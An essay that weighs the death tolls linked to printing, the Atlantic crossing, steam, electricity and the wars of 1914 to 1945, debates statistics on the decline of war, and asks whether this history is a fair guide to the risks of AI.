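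Ideology matters most in explaining the genocides and the Soviet famine. Nazi ideology, not railways or radio, made Jews the victims of the Holocaust, and the Nazis used trains to deport them even when the army was short of transport. In 1932 and 1933, Soviet officials took grain from starving villages and continued to export some of it, in the name of building a socialist industrial economy. They used trains and telegraphs to reach the villages, but an older state with enough soldiers and carts could have done much the same.

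Technology could still have played a large role. A German soldier killed at Verdun in 1916 might have survived if there had been no alliance with Austria, no railways or no synthetic nitrogen.

### Killing on the same scale without industry

The Taiping Rebellion, the Chinese religious war of 1850 to 1864, shows that a war could kill tens of millions of people without industrial technology. By most estimates, its toll of 20 million to 30 million was at least as high as that of the First World War. China had no railways until 1876, and both sides fought mainly with swords, spears, muskets and old-fashioned cannon, though some government forces acquired modern rifles and steamships near the end. Most of the victims died of hunger and disease after armies stripped the Yangtze valley of food.

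The world wars differed from the Taiping Rebellion mainly in how fast they killed people. The Taiping Rebellion killed about 1.4 million to 2.1 million people a year, the First World War about 3.5 million to 5.2 million, and the Second about 8 million to 14 million. The world's population grew from about 1.2 billion in 1850 to 2.3 billion in 1939, which accounts for some but not most of the increase.

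Industrial technology was not enough to cause mass killing either. From 1871 to 1914 the great powers of western and central Europe did not fight one another, although all of them had railways and all except Britain had conscript armies. Technology seems to have affected how quickly people died in a war, and how many countries joined it, more than whether the war began.

### The evidence that would settle the question

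Testing whether these technologies made societies less safe would require many groups of rival states with the same disputes, some of which got railways, radio or synthetic nitrogen a generation later than the rest. In 1914 there was only one such group, and its members copied one another's inventions within a few years. Comparing districts with good and bad radio reception can show how radio affected votes, but not how it affected deaths in a world war that reached both.

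It is easier to ask what would have happened if one invention had come later. If BASF had opened its ammonia plant in 1923 instead of 1913, Germany might have had to stop fighting sooner. But its generals expected a short war, so they would probably have started it anyway, and nobody knows what they would have done when the shells ran out. The effect of slower railways is even less clear. Armies would have been smaller and fought fewer enormous battles, but they would also have gone back to taking their food from villages, which made the Thirty Years' War so deadly for civilians.

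The Napoleonic Wars offer a very rough comparison for the First World War. From 1803 to 1815, they killed perhaps 3.5 million to 6 million people, about 2% to 3% of Europe's population, without railways or high explosives. The same share of Europe's population in 1914 would be about 10 million to 14 million people. The First World War killed 15 million to 22 million, which is 1 million to 12 million more. Attributing all of that difference to technology would be a guess, because the two wars also had different aims and alliances. Still, the comparison suggests that a large European war in 1914 would have killed millions of people even with the technology of 1815.

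### Rules, deterrence and luck after 1945

Governments tried to limit new weapons before 1945. Germany first used chlorine gas on a large scale in 1915, and a 1925 treaty banned the use of poison gas in war. European armies largely obeyed the treaty on the battlefields of the Second World War, though Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1920 to prevent another war, had no army and could not stop Italy from invading Ethiopia or Japan from invading China.

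The institutions created from 1945 onward were stronger. The United Nations Charter of 1945 banned wars of aggression and gave the great powers a veto, partly to keep them from leaving the organization. States agreed to outlaw genocide in 1948 and to protect civilians in wartime in 1949. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel, the raw materials of arms production, under a common authority. The Western occupying powers broke up Germany's state-controlled radio into regional public stations so that no future chancellor could take over all of it at once.

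Rules for nuclear weapons took longer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and one year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000, and has since fallen to about 12,000.

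The great powers have not fought a third world war, though American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz credited nuclear weapons for this, arguing that no leader could expect to gain from a war that would destroy his own country. Others credit trade, the spread of democracy or the post-war institutions. All these changes came within a few years of one another, so we can't tell from the long peace which mattered most.

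Luck also played a part. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine near Cuba to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Neither navy had planned for the submarine's crew to mistake the signal for an attack. That weakens the optimistic view that the safeguards worked because a person had the chance to stop and think in both cases.

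Eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 2%, so a risk that high is unlikely. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would have been:

**0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45**

If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of the same peaceful record would therefore have been almost 50%.

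## Adding up the costs across the cases

The disasters that accompanied the five upheavals killed between about 125 million and 220 million people. New technology may account for as few as 13 million of those deaths or as many as 150 million. More than four-fifths of either total comes from two cases: the European crossing to the Americas, and the wars, massacres and famines of 1914 to 1945. It is debatable whether the crossing belongs in the comparison.

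### The cases side by side

| Case | Deaths | Share of affected population | Share of world population | Years | Adjustment lag | Who paid | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing: wars of religion | 6.5–12 million | 17–32% of France and the Empire | 1.2–2.2% | 1562–1648 | 131 years, to the Peace of Westphalia | Villagers and townspeople in the path of armies | Readers, merchants, princes who took Church land |
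| Printing: witch trials | 45,000 | 0.06% | Under 0.01% | 1450–1750 | 33–101 years in Paris | Mostly women | Few people besides printers |
| Americas: population collapse | 39–72 million | About 90% | 7–13% | 1492–1600 | 50 years (ban on most enslavement) to 312 (smallpox vaccine) | Indigenous peoples | Settlers and European crowns; later, farmers in the Old World |
| Atlantic slave trade | 1.8–6 million | 14% of captives died at sea | 0.2–0.8% | About 1500–1867 | 315 years, from Columbus to Britain's ban | Africans | Traders, planters, buyers of sugar and cotton |
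| Steam-powered factories | 0.45–2.7 million | 5–30% of the average urban population | 0.04–0.2% | 1820–1870 | 62 years (factory inspectors) to 104 (sewers) | Workers in towns and their children | Mill owners; later, most people |
| Electric power | 40,000–90,000 | 0.05–0.1% of American births | Under 0.01% | 1938–1962 | 1 year (fire rules) to 81 (smoke) | Infants near power stations | Homes with electricity |
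| Wars, massacres and famines | 77–128 million | About 17% in Poland | 4–6% | 1914–1945 | 31 years, to the UN Charter | Civilians and conscripts, above all in Eastern Europe and China | Later, people fed with synthetic fertiliser |

The figures for the Americas measure population decline, not deaths. The upper figure for the slave trade includes an estimate of about 4 million deaths on land, which nobody has counted.

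The lower figure for steam is based on 1 additional death per 1,000 townspeople a year. The higher one is based on about 6, the number implied by the gap in life expectancy between the large English towns and the country as a whole. The electricity row covers only American infants killed by smoke from power stations. Its higher figure comes from applying the 1962 death rate to the whole period, and its lower one from assuming that deaths grew in proportion to electricity production.

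The table leaves out the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920. Attributing a quarter of its deaths to the war's troopships and camps would add 4 million to 25 million.

### Two sets of shares

The share of each toll assigned to technology below is a judgement based on the evidence for that case, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Case | Low share | High share | Deaths at low share | Deaths at high share |
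|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars of religion | 10%: rulers already had reasons to fight | 50%: without pamphlets, Luther's revolt might have stayed as local as the Hussites' | 0.7–1.2 million | 3.3–6 million |
| Witch trials | 5%: trials surged decades after the first manuals | 30%: distant courts learned the same theory from books | About 2,000 | About 14,000 |
| Population collapse | 10%: counts only conquest and forced labour | 100%: without ships there was no contact | 3.9–7.2 million | 39–72 million |
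| Slave trade | 50%: some captives came from wars that would have happened anyway | 100%: the trade needed ships | 0.9–3 million | 1.8–6 million |
| Steam-powered factories | 0%: without machines, a growing population might have starved | 50%: mills drew people into deadly towns | 0 | 0.2–1.4 million |
| Electric power | 0%: running water and refrigerators saved about as many infants | 100%: the smoke came from making electricity | 0 | 40,000–90,000 |
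| Wars, massacres and famines | 10%: hunger and rifles did much of the killing | 50%: a war on Napoleon's scale might have killed half as many | 7.7–12.8 million | 39–64 million |
| **Total** | | | **13–24 million** | **83–150 million** |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the shares. The total less than doubles when the highest death tolls replace the lowest, but it grows about sixfold when the high shares replace the low ones. More accurate death tolls would therefore narrow the estimate much less than a better understanding of causes.

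The collapse in the Americas and the wars of 1914 to 1945 make up between 83% and 94% of the total, depending on the figures used. Without them, the total drops to between 1.6 million and 4.2 million at the low shares, and between 5 million and 13 million at the high ones. Leaving out only the collapse in the Americas gives 9 million to 17 million at the low shares and 44 million to 77 million at the high ones. At the high shares, whether we count epidemics among peoples who had not adopted the technology affects the total far more than new evidence about pamphlets, cotton mills or power stations would be likely to.

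Around 1600, the world had roughly 550 million people with a life expectancy of about 30, so about 18 million people died each year. The low total equals about one year of deaths at that rate, and the high total equals four and a half to eight years, spread over more than four centuries. On that scale, the transitions added little to the average person's risk of dying. But the risk was very uneven, and it was far above the world average in central Mexico in 1545 and Warsaw in 1943.

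### Six centuries of war deaths

The political scientist Peter Brecke has catalogued violent conflicts since 1400, and his catalogue can be used to check whether the worst periods coincide with new technologies. It lists 3,708 conflicts, according to OER Project's *Data Exploration War and Peace*. Brecke counts political fighting between organised groups, or attacks by such groups on civilians, that killed at least 32 people in a year. He tries to include deaths from hunger and disease.

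The record is incomplete, especially for early centuries and places outside Europe. Our World in Data's *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) quotes Brecke's own view that the catalogue could easily grow by 20% or more. To produce a yearly series, Our World in Data spreads each war's deaths evenly over its duration and enters 32 deaths for any conflict with no estimate. The missing conflicts and the low default make poorly documented centuries look safer than they were.

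Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* reports death rates read off a chart of these data: about 15 per 10,000 people for the Thirty Years' War, 9 for the First World War, 20 for the Second, and 0.2 for 2000, about the same as in 1400. The death tolls historians now use imply 36 to 62 per 10,000 a year for the Second World War, well above the chart's figure, so the chart is better for comparing periods than for measuring any one of them.

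The seventeenth-century peak also can't be due to the Thirty Years' War alone. That war killed at most about 5 per 10,000 of the world's people a year. Most of the other deaths were probably in China, where the Ming dynasty was collapsing after centuries of cheap printed books and without any Reformation. The peak therefore probably includes many Chinese deaths that can't be blamed on Gutenberg's press.

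### Why murder declined while wars grew

Serious violence between individuals, by contrast, declined remarkably in Europe between the mid-sixteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to the criminologist Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*. HumanProgress cites his estimates of about 24 homicides a year per 100,000 people in fifteenth-century England and 30 to 60 in the Netherlands. The rate in much of western Europe is now about 1.

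These figures are uncertain. Our World in Data warns that the older records are often fragmentary, and it plots an estimate for a whole period as one point at its midpoint. *Hard numbers*, a critique of the homicide statistics, disputes the claim of a steady decline and argues that researchers need to pay more attention to the data's limits and historical context. The fall from 24 to 1 is so large that it is probably real, but its timing is much less certain.

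The growth of the state contributed to both the decline in murder and the growth of armies. A king with reliable tax collectors and courts could stop nobles from feuding and let their tenants take disputes to a judge instead of seeking revenge. Eisner found that killings by members of the elite fell disproportionately, and that fights between men in public places became rarer. The king could also use his tax revenue to raise a larger army.

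War deaths also depend on far fewer people's decisions than murders do. A country's homicide rate is the result of thousands of separate quarrels, so one quarrel hardly changes it, but a handful of ministers can start a war that kills millions. A single year of the Thirty Years' War killed as large a share of the Empire's people as 31 to 54 years of murder at the fifteenth-century English rate. A society can therefore make its streets much safer and still become more dangerous overall if it fights one such war in a century.

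### What world averages leave out

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* charts six measures of human well-being and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six changed sharply soon after 1800. Before that, hardly anything that historians write about moved them for long. World life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialisation, then rose by about 36. In 1990 dollars, income per person stayed between about $90 and $200 a year until 1800 and reached more than $6,500 by 2000.

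Even the worst disasters left little trace on the graph of world population, where the Second World War is a small kink in a rising curve. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's people and Genghis Khan's conquests 9.5%. He puts the fall of the Ming at 4.6%, the 1918 influenza at 3.3%, the Second World War at 2.9%, the Thirty Years' War at 1.4% and the First World War at 0.8%.

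His list covers only events that lasted three decades or less, so it leaves out the population collapse in the Americas. The world lost about a tenth of its people in that collapse, which would otherwise have ranked it level with the Black Death. A list with a time limit will miss slow disasters, which can be as deadly as fast ones.

The charts' flat lines before 1800 are also partly an assumption. The Twitter user CarwilBJ complained that several of the series project conditions around 1800 back to the beginning of history, which is true of some of them. Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line for life expectancy because historians think it fluctuated between 25 and 30, and he entered zero for democracy in every year before 1800 because his source starts there. He says that real data would show downward spikes during catastrophes such as the Black Death. The rise after 1800 is real, but the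 charts don't show how bad these earlier catastrophes were.

A world average would hide a regional catastrophe even with perfect data. Indigenous Americans were about 11% of the world's people in 1492. If life expectancy fell from 30 years to 15 in the Americas during the epidemics and stayed at 30 everywhere else, the world average would drop by less than two years. The average gives a population less weight as more of its people die, so by 1600, when Indigenous Americans were about 1% of the world's people, the same fall in life expectancy would lower it by only about two months.

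The measures also leave out happiness, trust and relationships, because Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on them. He tried to chart the share of people who were enslaved but gave up, so the measures don't reflect the Atlantic slave trade either.

### Why a few wars do most of the killing

Harms are heavy-tailed when a few very large events make up most of the total. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the statistics of war, found that about 2% of wars caused 80% of the deaths. The pattern still holds, as a researcher at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program told KNAU (2026) that the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of deaths in conflicts involving states in 2025.

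The computer scientist Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 soldiers in battle and the largest, the Second World War, more than 16.6 million. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fit a simple rule:

**chance that a war kills at least x soldiers ≈ (7,061 ÷ x)^0.53**

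Under this rule, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. Human heights follow a very different pattern, but Clauset imagines Americans whose heights were distributed like the sizes of wars, with the same average as today. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured only a thousand of these people would get the average badly wrong, most likely far too low.

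A historian who estimates the danger of war from a few decades has the same problem. Suppose a disaster that kills 10 million people has a 1% chance of happening each year. The true average is 100,000 deaths a year, but no 80-year record could match it, because the recorded average would be zero with no such disaster and at least 125,000 with one or more.

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb tried to correct for this in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. From the distribution of death tolls, they estimated what the average would be if it reflected very large wars that could have happened but by chance did not, with the world's population as the upper limit on deaths. Their estimate of the true average was at least 1.6 times the recorded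 one. It depends heavily on how the largest possible wars behave, which nobody has observed, so the finding that the recorded average is too low is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

### Is war in decline?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined. His claim about war is narrower than many critics suppose. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, he says that wars between great powers became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, and that wars among great powers and developed states then fell essentially to zero. He does not say that another huge war is impossible.

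Cirillo and Taleb reply that the quiet period is too short to prove anything. In their data, the average gap between conflicts that killed at least 5 million people was 93 years. If such conflicts occur at random, the chance of getting through 60 years without one is:

**e^(−60/93) ≈ 0.52**

When they scaled past death tolls to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years, and the same calculation gave about 18%. Neither result is unusual enough to show that the world has changed. They also found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500.

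Clauset tested whether the long peace is evidence of a real change in the pattern of war. He counted 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To simulate histories in which nothing changed in 1945, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly reshuffled their sizes. In 62% of the simulations, some period was at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. The present pattern would have to last about another 100 years from 2003 to be strong evidence of change. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gives 100 to 140 years and says that information about who was fighting, where and why might reduce the time needed.

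His model also puts the chance of another war as deadly for soldiers as the Second World War at 43% per century. A simple calculation shows where this comes from. One of the 95 wars was that large, and about 52 wars start in a century:

**1 − (94/95)⁵² ≈ 0.42**

The estimate therefore depends on a single event, the Second World War. The data can't rule out that a war like it happens only once in a thousand years, in which case the estimate is far too high.

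The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that a war that has killed 1,000 soldiers has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. If 50 wars in a century each carry that risk, the chance of at least one on that scale is about 64%. He put the chance of a war killing more than 1% of the world's population in battle at 13% per century.

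These studies show only that chance could explain the long peace. Pinker points out that Taleb gives no evidence that France and Germany are as likely to fight now as they were in 1910. He also cites changes that a list of dates and death tolls leaves out, such as shorter military service, lower military spending as a share of the economy and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since weakened the point about conquest.

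Clauset and Braumoeller both used a list that includes a war before 1914 only if Britain or France recognised the states fighting it. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that this list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion and the American Civil War. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later improvement.

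Spagat and colleagues used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 1 in 10,000. The evidence for a decline is still good for wars that killed more than about 4,000 soldiers.

The evidence of a decline is weak for the very largest wars. The list has 3 wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed in action before 1900, 7 between 1900 and 1950, and 4 afterwards. Such wars have been rarer since 1950 than in the half-century before, but more frequent than in the nineteenth century. With so few cases, even a large improvement would be hard to detect. Spagat and colleagues calculate that, for wars above the median size, a standard test would miss a 30% drop in frequency more than half the time.

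Part of the dispute is whether to divide war deaths by population. Clauset objects that this treats every additional person as a source of violence, as though doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. That is a good objection to using rates to explain how wars start. But a rate is the right measure of how likely a person is to die in a war, and by that measure the evidence for a decline since 1950 is considerably stronger.

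A quiet period can end quickly. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter 2020), a review of Braumoeller's book, noted that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and had not had such a long break since before Napoleon. Less than two years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024.

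About 244,600 people died in armed conflict in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 of them, the most since 1994 (Gunnarsson 2026, *UCDP*). The total is about 0.3 deaths per 10,000 people, less than a hundredth of the yearly rate in the Second World War, though that rate includes deaths from hunger and disease and the 2025 figure does not. Neither several good decades nor four bad years are enough to show whether the long peace is permanent or has ended.

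### Long-run gains, immediate losses and the worst case

The same invention can make later generations better off, leave the people who lived through the change worse off, and make a much larger disaster possible. People who argue about whether past technologies made the world safer are often talking about different effects.

The long-run balance is very probably positive so far. If each of 150 million victims lost 40 years, the total loss was 6 billion years of life. If each of the roughly 8 billion people alive today gains 36 years, the total gain is about 288 billion. Technology was not the only cause of either the longer lives or the wars, but even if only a tenth of the gain is due to technology, that is still almost five times the highest estimate of the loss. This comparison assumes that years gained by some people can offset years lost by others, which many would reject when the dead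 were enslaved or conquered and the survivors were not their descendants.

The effects on the generations that lived through these changes varied from case to case. Indigenous Americans, enslaved Africans and handloom weavers clearly lost, while most Americans gained from electricity within their own lifetimes. Printing did little harm for its first 70 years, so the people who died in the wars of religion belonged to later generations than those who saw it arrive.

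The worst possible disaster has clearly grown larger. No war in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the world's people, and they observe that a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia. Ships, railways, aircraft and finally nuclear missiles removed the protection of distance. Pinker accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive, and he concludes that whether the world is then "safer" overall is a matter of semantics.

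He is right that one word can't describe both changes, but people still have to weigh them against each other. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would take away about 40 billion years of life if each victim lost 40 years. That would cancel the entire gain from technology if technology deserves a tenth of the credit for longer lives, and about a seventh of the gain if it deserves all the credit. A 0.1% annual risk of such a war amounts to an average of a million deaths a year, four times the number killed in all the conflicts of 2025, even though most centuries would pass without such a war.

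The historical record also does not show whether the world would recover. Muehlhauser guesses that losing about 15% of humanity within three decades could reverse the gains since 1800. He reached that figure by multiplying the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza by about four. He calls the choice somewhat arbitrary, because no disaster since industrialisation has come close to that scale.

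## Whether past technologies are a fair guide to AI

People who draw opposite lessons for AI from printing, steam and electricity mostly agree on what happened. They disagree about which parts of that history resemble AI, and about how much any of it can teach us about a technology that can plan and act for itself.

### Going ahead without foresight

In a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen writes that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific account of the future as unlikely, including those in which AI destroys humanity. He also suspects that people who argue about AI risk for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easy to describe destruction but hard to explain how a transformed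 society would hold together.

Cowen then argues that society cannot stay as it is. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and fairly slow technological change, and he expects that period to end with or without AI. If upheaval is coming anyway, he would rather have the benefits of AI along with it, and would rather the United States led its development than China. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", just as he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press. He still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

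History supports Cowen's first step fairly well. A printer in 1460 could not have predicted the Thirty Years' War. People have sometimes foreseen nearer dangers early enough to act, as when New York State ordered companies to bury their wires five years before John Feeks died. This is consistent with Cowen's view, since he allows that short-term prediction is possible.

His conclusion is harder to defend. He expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", but if nobody can foresee AI's effects, as he argues, nobody can foresee that either. Printing is a comforting example partly because we know how it turned out. Societies also have options besides accepting or refusing a technology. European rulers, for example, could have kept their presses and still agreed to the terms of the Peace of Westphalia 50 years earlier.

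The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

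Alexander also considers a version of the argument that gives extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of 100 possible futures. In the case of the alien ship, the aliens might be traders, scientists or missionaries, or they might all be dead. Anyone can lengthen such a list by dividing the peaceful outcomes more finely, which would make an attack look less likely without changing anything about the ship.

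Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness, because ignorance alone supports neither a low estimate nor a high one. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knew nothing about the starship would then give 50% each to "it will attack", "it will trade" and "it is empty", and those probabilities can't all be right.

He is more convincing when he complains that Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" without giving a number. Alexander put the chance at 33%. Cowen's phrase could mean 10% or 1%, and even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people equals 80 million deaths on average, about the same as the lower estimate for the wars, massacres and famines of 1914 to 1945.

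### Fears that came to nothing

Old fears about new inventions are another source of comfort. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recalls some that "we chuckle at" now, and advises governments to address a technology's actual effects rather than broad fears about it. The law professor Gregory Dickinson sees a recurring pattern of wonder, then fear, then legislation, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that the resulting laws protect established companies and suppress experiments.

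The history of electricity supports both sides of that argument. Thomas Edison proposed a ban on alternating current that would have protected his own business, but the insurers' wiring rules addressed a real danger, and electricity kept spreading.

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) examine past fears that machines would destroy jobs, that they would make work inhuman, and that progress would run out. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer wished never to see sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands". In 1935 the American economist Ewan Clague expected machines to go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. In 1995 a union leader predicted that 2% of the world's workforce would be enough by 2025 to produce everything people wanted.

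Mokyr and colleagues found no evidence that machinery caused large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Machines replaced only some human activities and created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New industries followed, so a weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Economists of the time largely failed to predict this.

The same paper concedes that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. It also says that people have greatly exaggerated the role of fear of machinery in the Luddite and Swing riots. Later evidence on the Swing riots counts against this claim, because the share of parishes that had riots was about twice as high among those with threshing machines as among those without.

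A shorter summary of the research is headlined *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*. That claim is much broader than the research, which covers work and economic growth and does not examine how often people correctly feared war, persecution or disease. Even on jobs, Mokyr and colleagues are cautious about AI. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read or make quick decisions. Because future machines may do all of these, the researchers call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, though they conclude that most workers will probably still have useful tasks.

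They also describe a reason for adopting machines that has nothing to do with whether people benefit. In 1765 William Mildmay, an English writer on trade, thought machinery might destroy the need for labour, but he recommended it because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. Each country can be right to adopt a technology even if they all end up worse off when every country adopts it. Cowen's point about China is a modern version of Mildmay's, and it may well be a good reason to compete, but it isn't evidence that the competition will end well.

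In a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disputes the argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compares it to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. A list of false alarms shows only that false alarms happen. To use it as a forecast, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

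He also notes that kings had some reason to worry that coffee houses would lead to revolution, since meetings there contributed to revolutions in England and France.

A rule that is nearly always right can be useless for predicting rare disasters. *Rock is Strong*, by thezvi, retells Alexander's story of a security guard who comes to assume that every strange noise is the wind. Suppose he hears one noise a week and burglars come once in 15 years. He will be right 779 times out of 780, but he will miss the burglary he was hired to stop.

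In the five historical cases, people's fears were a poor guide to the danger. The Church correctly feared that printing would spread heresy, but New Yorkers panicked about overhead wires, which killed very few of them. Hardly anyone in 1492 could have feared that ships would bring smallpox to the Americas.

### Whether the first generations usually lose

David Manheim argues in a 2026 essay that the greatest technological changes harmed most of the people they immediately affected. His main examples are agriculture and industry. Farming produced more food, but he says it led to about 10,000 years of worse health and shorter lives.

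Manheim has only two examples, and he admits that they gave him the idea, so they can't also serve as an independent test of it. To widen the sample, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. It listed agriculture, writing, iron, fossil fuels, and electricity (grouped with computing and telecommunications). When he asked about their near-term effects, it listed only benefits, such as cheap, strong tools. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative for most of the people immediately affected, and it made that case for all five.

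Manheim calls this a leading question and adds that the chatbot knew his earlier work. A chatbot can produce a plausible case for almost anything, so the second answer adds very little evidence, and the first is no better as evidence for the optimists.

His figures for industry are also open to challenge. He writes that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, but that is closer to the share of workers in all manufacturing, including work done at home and in small workshops. Textile mills, the main factory industry, employed about 420,000 people, less than 2% of the UK population. Whether industry harmed most of the people it affected therefore depends on who counts as affected. Handloom weavers and families in the worst parts of Manchester were probably worse off, but a villager who could now buy cheap cotton shirts may not have been.

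A reader of the essay raised similar objections, pointing out that large cities had been deadly since ancient Rome and that child labour was normal long before factories. The reader also thought electricity and telecommunications had spread much more smoothly, and Manheim agreed that electricity was arguable.

He also lists vaccines, modern sanitation, infection control, refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles as technologies that he thinks did good from the start. He thinks this is because inventions that directly improve health or comfort help people at once, while those that change production or help groups to coordinate tend to give more power to people who already have it. The slave trade and German radio after Hitler took control of the stations both fit this explanation well. Electricity fits less well, because it transformed factories but quickly benefited most of the people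 it reached.

Manheim's forecast is narrower than his account of history. It applies only if, in 2040, people who hoped to transform humanity with technology agree that superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future. In that case, he gives 2:1 odds (67%) that people will also widely agree that AI was clearly net negative for some period along the way. These odds don't measure how likely the good future is. The forecast could also come true without much harm, because the bad period could last only a few weeks.

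Manheim expects any bad period to be short because the one that followed agriculture lasted 10,000 years and the one that followed industrialization lasted about 100. Two cases can't establish a trend, and a shorter disaster can still be worse. The Second World War lasted a fifth as long as the Thirty Years' War and killed about ten times as many people. Manheim also says that the depth of the bad period matters enormously, and that it could include biological weapons or nuclear war.

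Another reader suggested that modern institutions might prevent such a period. Finding oil has often harmed countries with weak governments, but Norway managed its oil well. Manheim replied that Norway escaped mainly because oil was a smaller part of its economy, though he agreed that institutions help. The history of electricity supports the reader's view, since existing institutions limited the damage from bad wiring. But Manheim's reply still matters for AI, because if AI comes to do most of a country's work, it will be a far larger part of the economy than oil is in Norway.

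### Counting the same history in three ways

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which something happened, and then adjust it for what is unusual about the new case. The result depends on which past cases they treat as similar, a set called the reference class.

For example, a case could count as harmful if the disasters linked to it killed at least 1% of the affected population, regardless of how much the technology was to blame. By the figures compared earlier, printing, the Atlantic crossing, steam-powered factories and the wars of 1914 to 1945 meet this threshold and electricity does not, so four of the five cases (80%) count as harmful.

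With so few cases, a simple percentage is too confident. If all five had been harmful, it would imply that harm was certain. A traditional correction, called the rule of succession, adds one imaginary harmful case and one harmless one:

**estimated chance = (harmful cases + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2)**

| Reference class | Harmful cases | Simple share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five upheavals | 4 of 5 | 80% | 71% |
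| The five upheavals plus Manheim's six beneficial technologies | 4 of 11 | 36% | 38% |
| More intelligent species replacing earlier ones | 12 of 12 | 100% | 93% |

The last row comes from Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander argues that people have to justify a reference class before using it. He imagines someone saying that none of the 100 major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the base rate for extinction is about 0%. He answers that about a dozen human-like species have given rise to more intelligent ones, and that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, so the base rate is about 100%. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and doesn't claim that the second class is the right one.

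The comparison between AI and a successor species is also imprecise. No human species designed its successor, some human species coexisted for many thousands of years, and most people today have some Neanderthal ancestors.

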